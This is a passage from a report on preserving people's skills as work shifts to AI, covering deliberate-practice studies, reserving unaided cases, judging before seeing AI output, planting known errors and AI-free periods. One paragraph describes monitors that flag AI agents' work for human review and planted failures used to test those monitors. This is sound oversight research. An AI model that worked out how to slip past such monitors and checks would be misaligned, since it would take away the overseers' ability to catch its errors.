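A correction in 2018 changed these figures by only one or two percentage points. Even in games, about three-quarters of the variation must have come from something else, such as ability, starting age or measurement error. In professions, the link was so weak that it could have been due to chance.

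Ericsson replied that Macnamara and colleagues had counted activities that were not deliberate practice, such as group lessons or practice without a teacher's guidance. In 2019, Ericsson and Kyle Harwell reanalysed only the studies that met a stricter definition. Practice then explained 29 percent of the variation, or 61 percent after they adjusted for people's imperfect memory of their past practice. Macnamara and Hambrick objected that Ericsson had changed his definition over the years and that some of his earlier studies would not meet it. The 61 percent figure also depends heavily on how unreliable one assumes people's memories to be.

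The low figure for professions is weaker evidence against workplace training than it looks. It comes from few studies, and researchers find it harder to define deliberate practice or measure performance in a profession than in chess. The figure also describes how much practice explains differences between people, not whether a given person improves with training. If every pilot in a study had practised equally, practice would explain none of the differences in their performance, even if none of them could fly safely without it.

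William McGaghie and colleagues (2011) combined 14 studies covering 633 medical trainees and found that simulator training with deliberate practice built clinical skills much better than traditional training. Most of these skills were well-defined procedures, such as inserting a catheter, that an instructor can break into steps and correct one by one. An overseer's skill is harder to break down, but planting known types of errors in the AI's work would at least make feedback possible.

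### Reserving a tenth of the cases

Perhaps the simplest proposal for work that uses AI is to keep some tasks for people. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system should occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to AI, purely to maintain their skill. This could slow the loss of skill among experienced staff and give newcomers tasks to learn on.

Suppose a department of ten radiologists reads 20,000 scans a year, and each scan takes six minutes with an AI tool and ten without it. If the department picks 10 percent of the scans at random to be read without the tool, each radiologist reads 200 a year unaided, or about four a week. The extra four minutes on each of these 2,000 scans add up to 133 hours a year, which increases the department's reading time by 6.7 percent and costs $20,000 at $150 an hour.

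Reading the reserved scans without the tool also puts patients at risk. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed, the reserved scans contain 100 bleeds. Radiologists who find 95 percent of bleeds with the tool and 90 percent without it would miss ten instead of five. The department could avoid many of the extra misses by running the tool after the radiologist has finished. If comparing the two answers takes a minute per scan, this adds 33 hours and brings the total cost to $25,000.

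The time cost depends mainly on how much faster AI makes the work.

| Time a task takes without AI, compared with AI | Extra working time if people do 10% unaided |
|---|---|
| 1.67 times as long (the scans above) | 7% |
| Twice as long | 10% |
| Five times as long | 40% |
| Ten times as long | 90% |

If a software company's programmers work ten times as fast with AI, having them do a tenth of their tasks without it for practice would almost double the total hours compared with using AI for everything. As AI improves, the same amount of practice adds proportionally more hours, so companies will be most tempted to drop it when their staff have the least other practice.

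Nobody has measured how much skill a 10 percent reserve would preserve. In the simple workforce equation, decay is proportional to the delegated share, so moving from full delegation to 90 percent would reduce the yearly loss only from 2 to 1.8 percent. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people in the retention studies who had some chance to practise avoided most of the monthly loss in accuracy, and the pilots in Taylor's trial benefited from two sessions in six months. If the same applied here, the yearly loss might fall to about half a percent.

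Some proposals reserve decisions for people to keep authority with them. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to list the decisions that only people may take, such as whether to deploy a new model. But making these decisions gives people little practice in the underlying work if AI agents have prepared all the evidence.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

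A less demanding option is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's, then decide whether to change it. They still practise on every case they handle this way, and the AI can still catch their mistakes. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design to measure how much people rely on the AI, by comparing their first and final answers.

Seeing a wrong answer first can mislead people. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) asked tutors and online participants to make decisions about tutoring. Both groups did worse on questions the AI got wrong when they could see its suggestion. When the suggestion was only a label, tutors were wrong on 66 percent of these questions and online participants on about 76 percent. The comparison group never saw any AI advice, so this only indirectly supports having people judge before they see the AI's answer.

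*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists "cognitive forcing" among the main ways to reduce over-reliance. It makes people think before they accept advice, for example by asking them to make their own decision first. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants disliked the designs that helped most, which is a problem for any employer who expects staff to use them for years.

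Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people stubborn. In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who did this were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this approach in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience rated ten aspects of 12 teaching videos on a five-point scale, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. When the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. No group looked at the videos a second time without AI, so some of this improvement could have come from looking again.

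The researchers had also altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44 percent of the 26 planted scores and with 10 percent of the scores that were about right. They caught 29 percent of the two-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors. The planted scores rarely moved the raters' own ratings in the wrong direction, partly because the raters seldom changed their ratings at all.

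Judging first did not make up for the raters' lack of knowledge. All 12 had accepted a video's account of cell division as essentially correct, although it put DNA copying in the wrong phase, an error the AI caught. One rater had commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge the account.

### Planting known errors

An employer can measure evaluation skill directly by planting errors in real work and counting how many of them employees catch. Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents. The US airport security agency projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the inspectors already know.

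They propose the same for the people who review AI agents at AI companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures to test the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, but reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them.

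Planting errors that test reviewers well takes work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, ten in each. The first set was too basic to separate good reviewers from better ones. Creating the improved set required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion, for example, removed the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. Human overseers also tend to miss omissions like this, so a test made only of wrong statements would overestimate their ability.

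The test also needs many planted errors. If reviewers find 40 of 50, their measured detection rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 67 and 89 percent. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 80 to 70 percent, an employer would need nearly 300 planted errors in each of the two periods it compares. A large department could manage this over a year, but a single reviewer would check too few errors to get a reliable score.

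Planting errors can change how people search. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If an employer plants so many errors that reviewers come to expect them, the reviewers will probably find more real errors too. That benefits patients and customers, but the measured detection rate no longer reflects how reviewers perform when errors are rare. Pistillo and colleagues similarly warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test. The employer also has to remove every planted error before releasing the work.

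A less intrusive method than inventing errors is to trace the ones that turn up anyway. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies record when each error in AI-generated work was found and whether a person had reviewed the work. This method misses errors that nobody finds.

Planted errors can show how well people check, but not how much checking is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through an example in which checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and missing an error wastes ten hours. Full checking then saves time only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts (27 minutes out of 600) contain an error. The calculation leaves out the value of having people who are still able to check the work if the AI gets worse.

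### Periods without AI

Finally, an employer could switch the AI off for a day or a week at a time, so that everyone has to work unaided, including people who would never volunteer to. Doing this one day in ten takes as much extra time as reserving 10 percent of cases. The employer also finds out whether staff could take over during an outage.

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies tested planned periods without AI as a remedy for skill loss. The colonoscopy studies come closest, because doctors in both Poland and Japan regularly worked without the tool. Unassisted detection fell in Poland but not in Japan, so regular work without AI does not guarantee that doctors keep their skills.

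The resuscitation trial suggests that short, frequent practice periods would preserve more skill than a single long one, although nobody knows whether this holds for reading scans or contracts. Feedback would probably matter too. A radiologist who misses a small bleed on a day without AI may never learn of it unless someone runs the tool on the same scans that evening and shows her the results.
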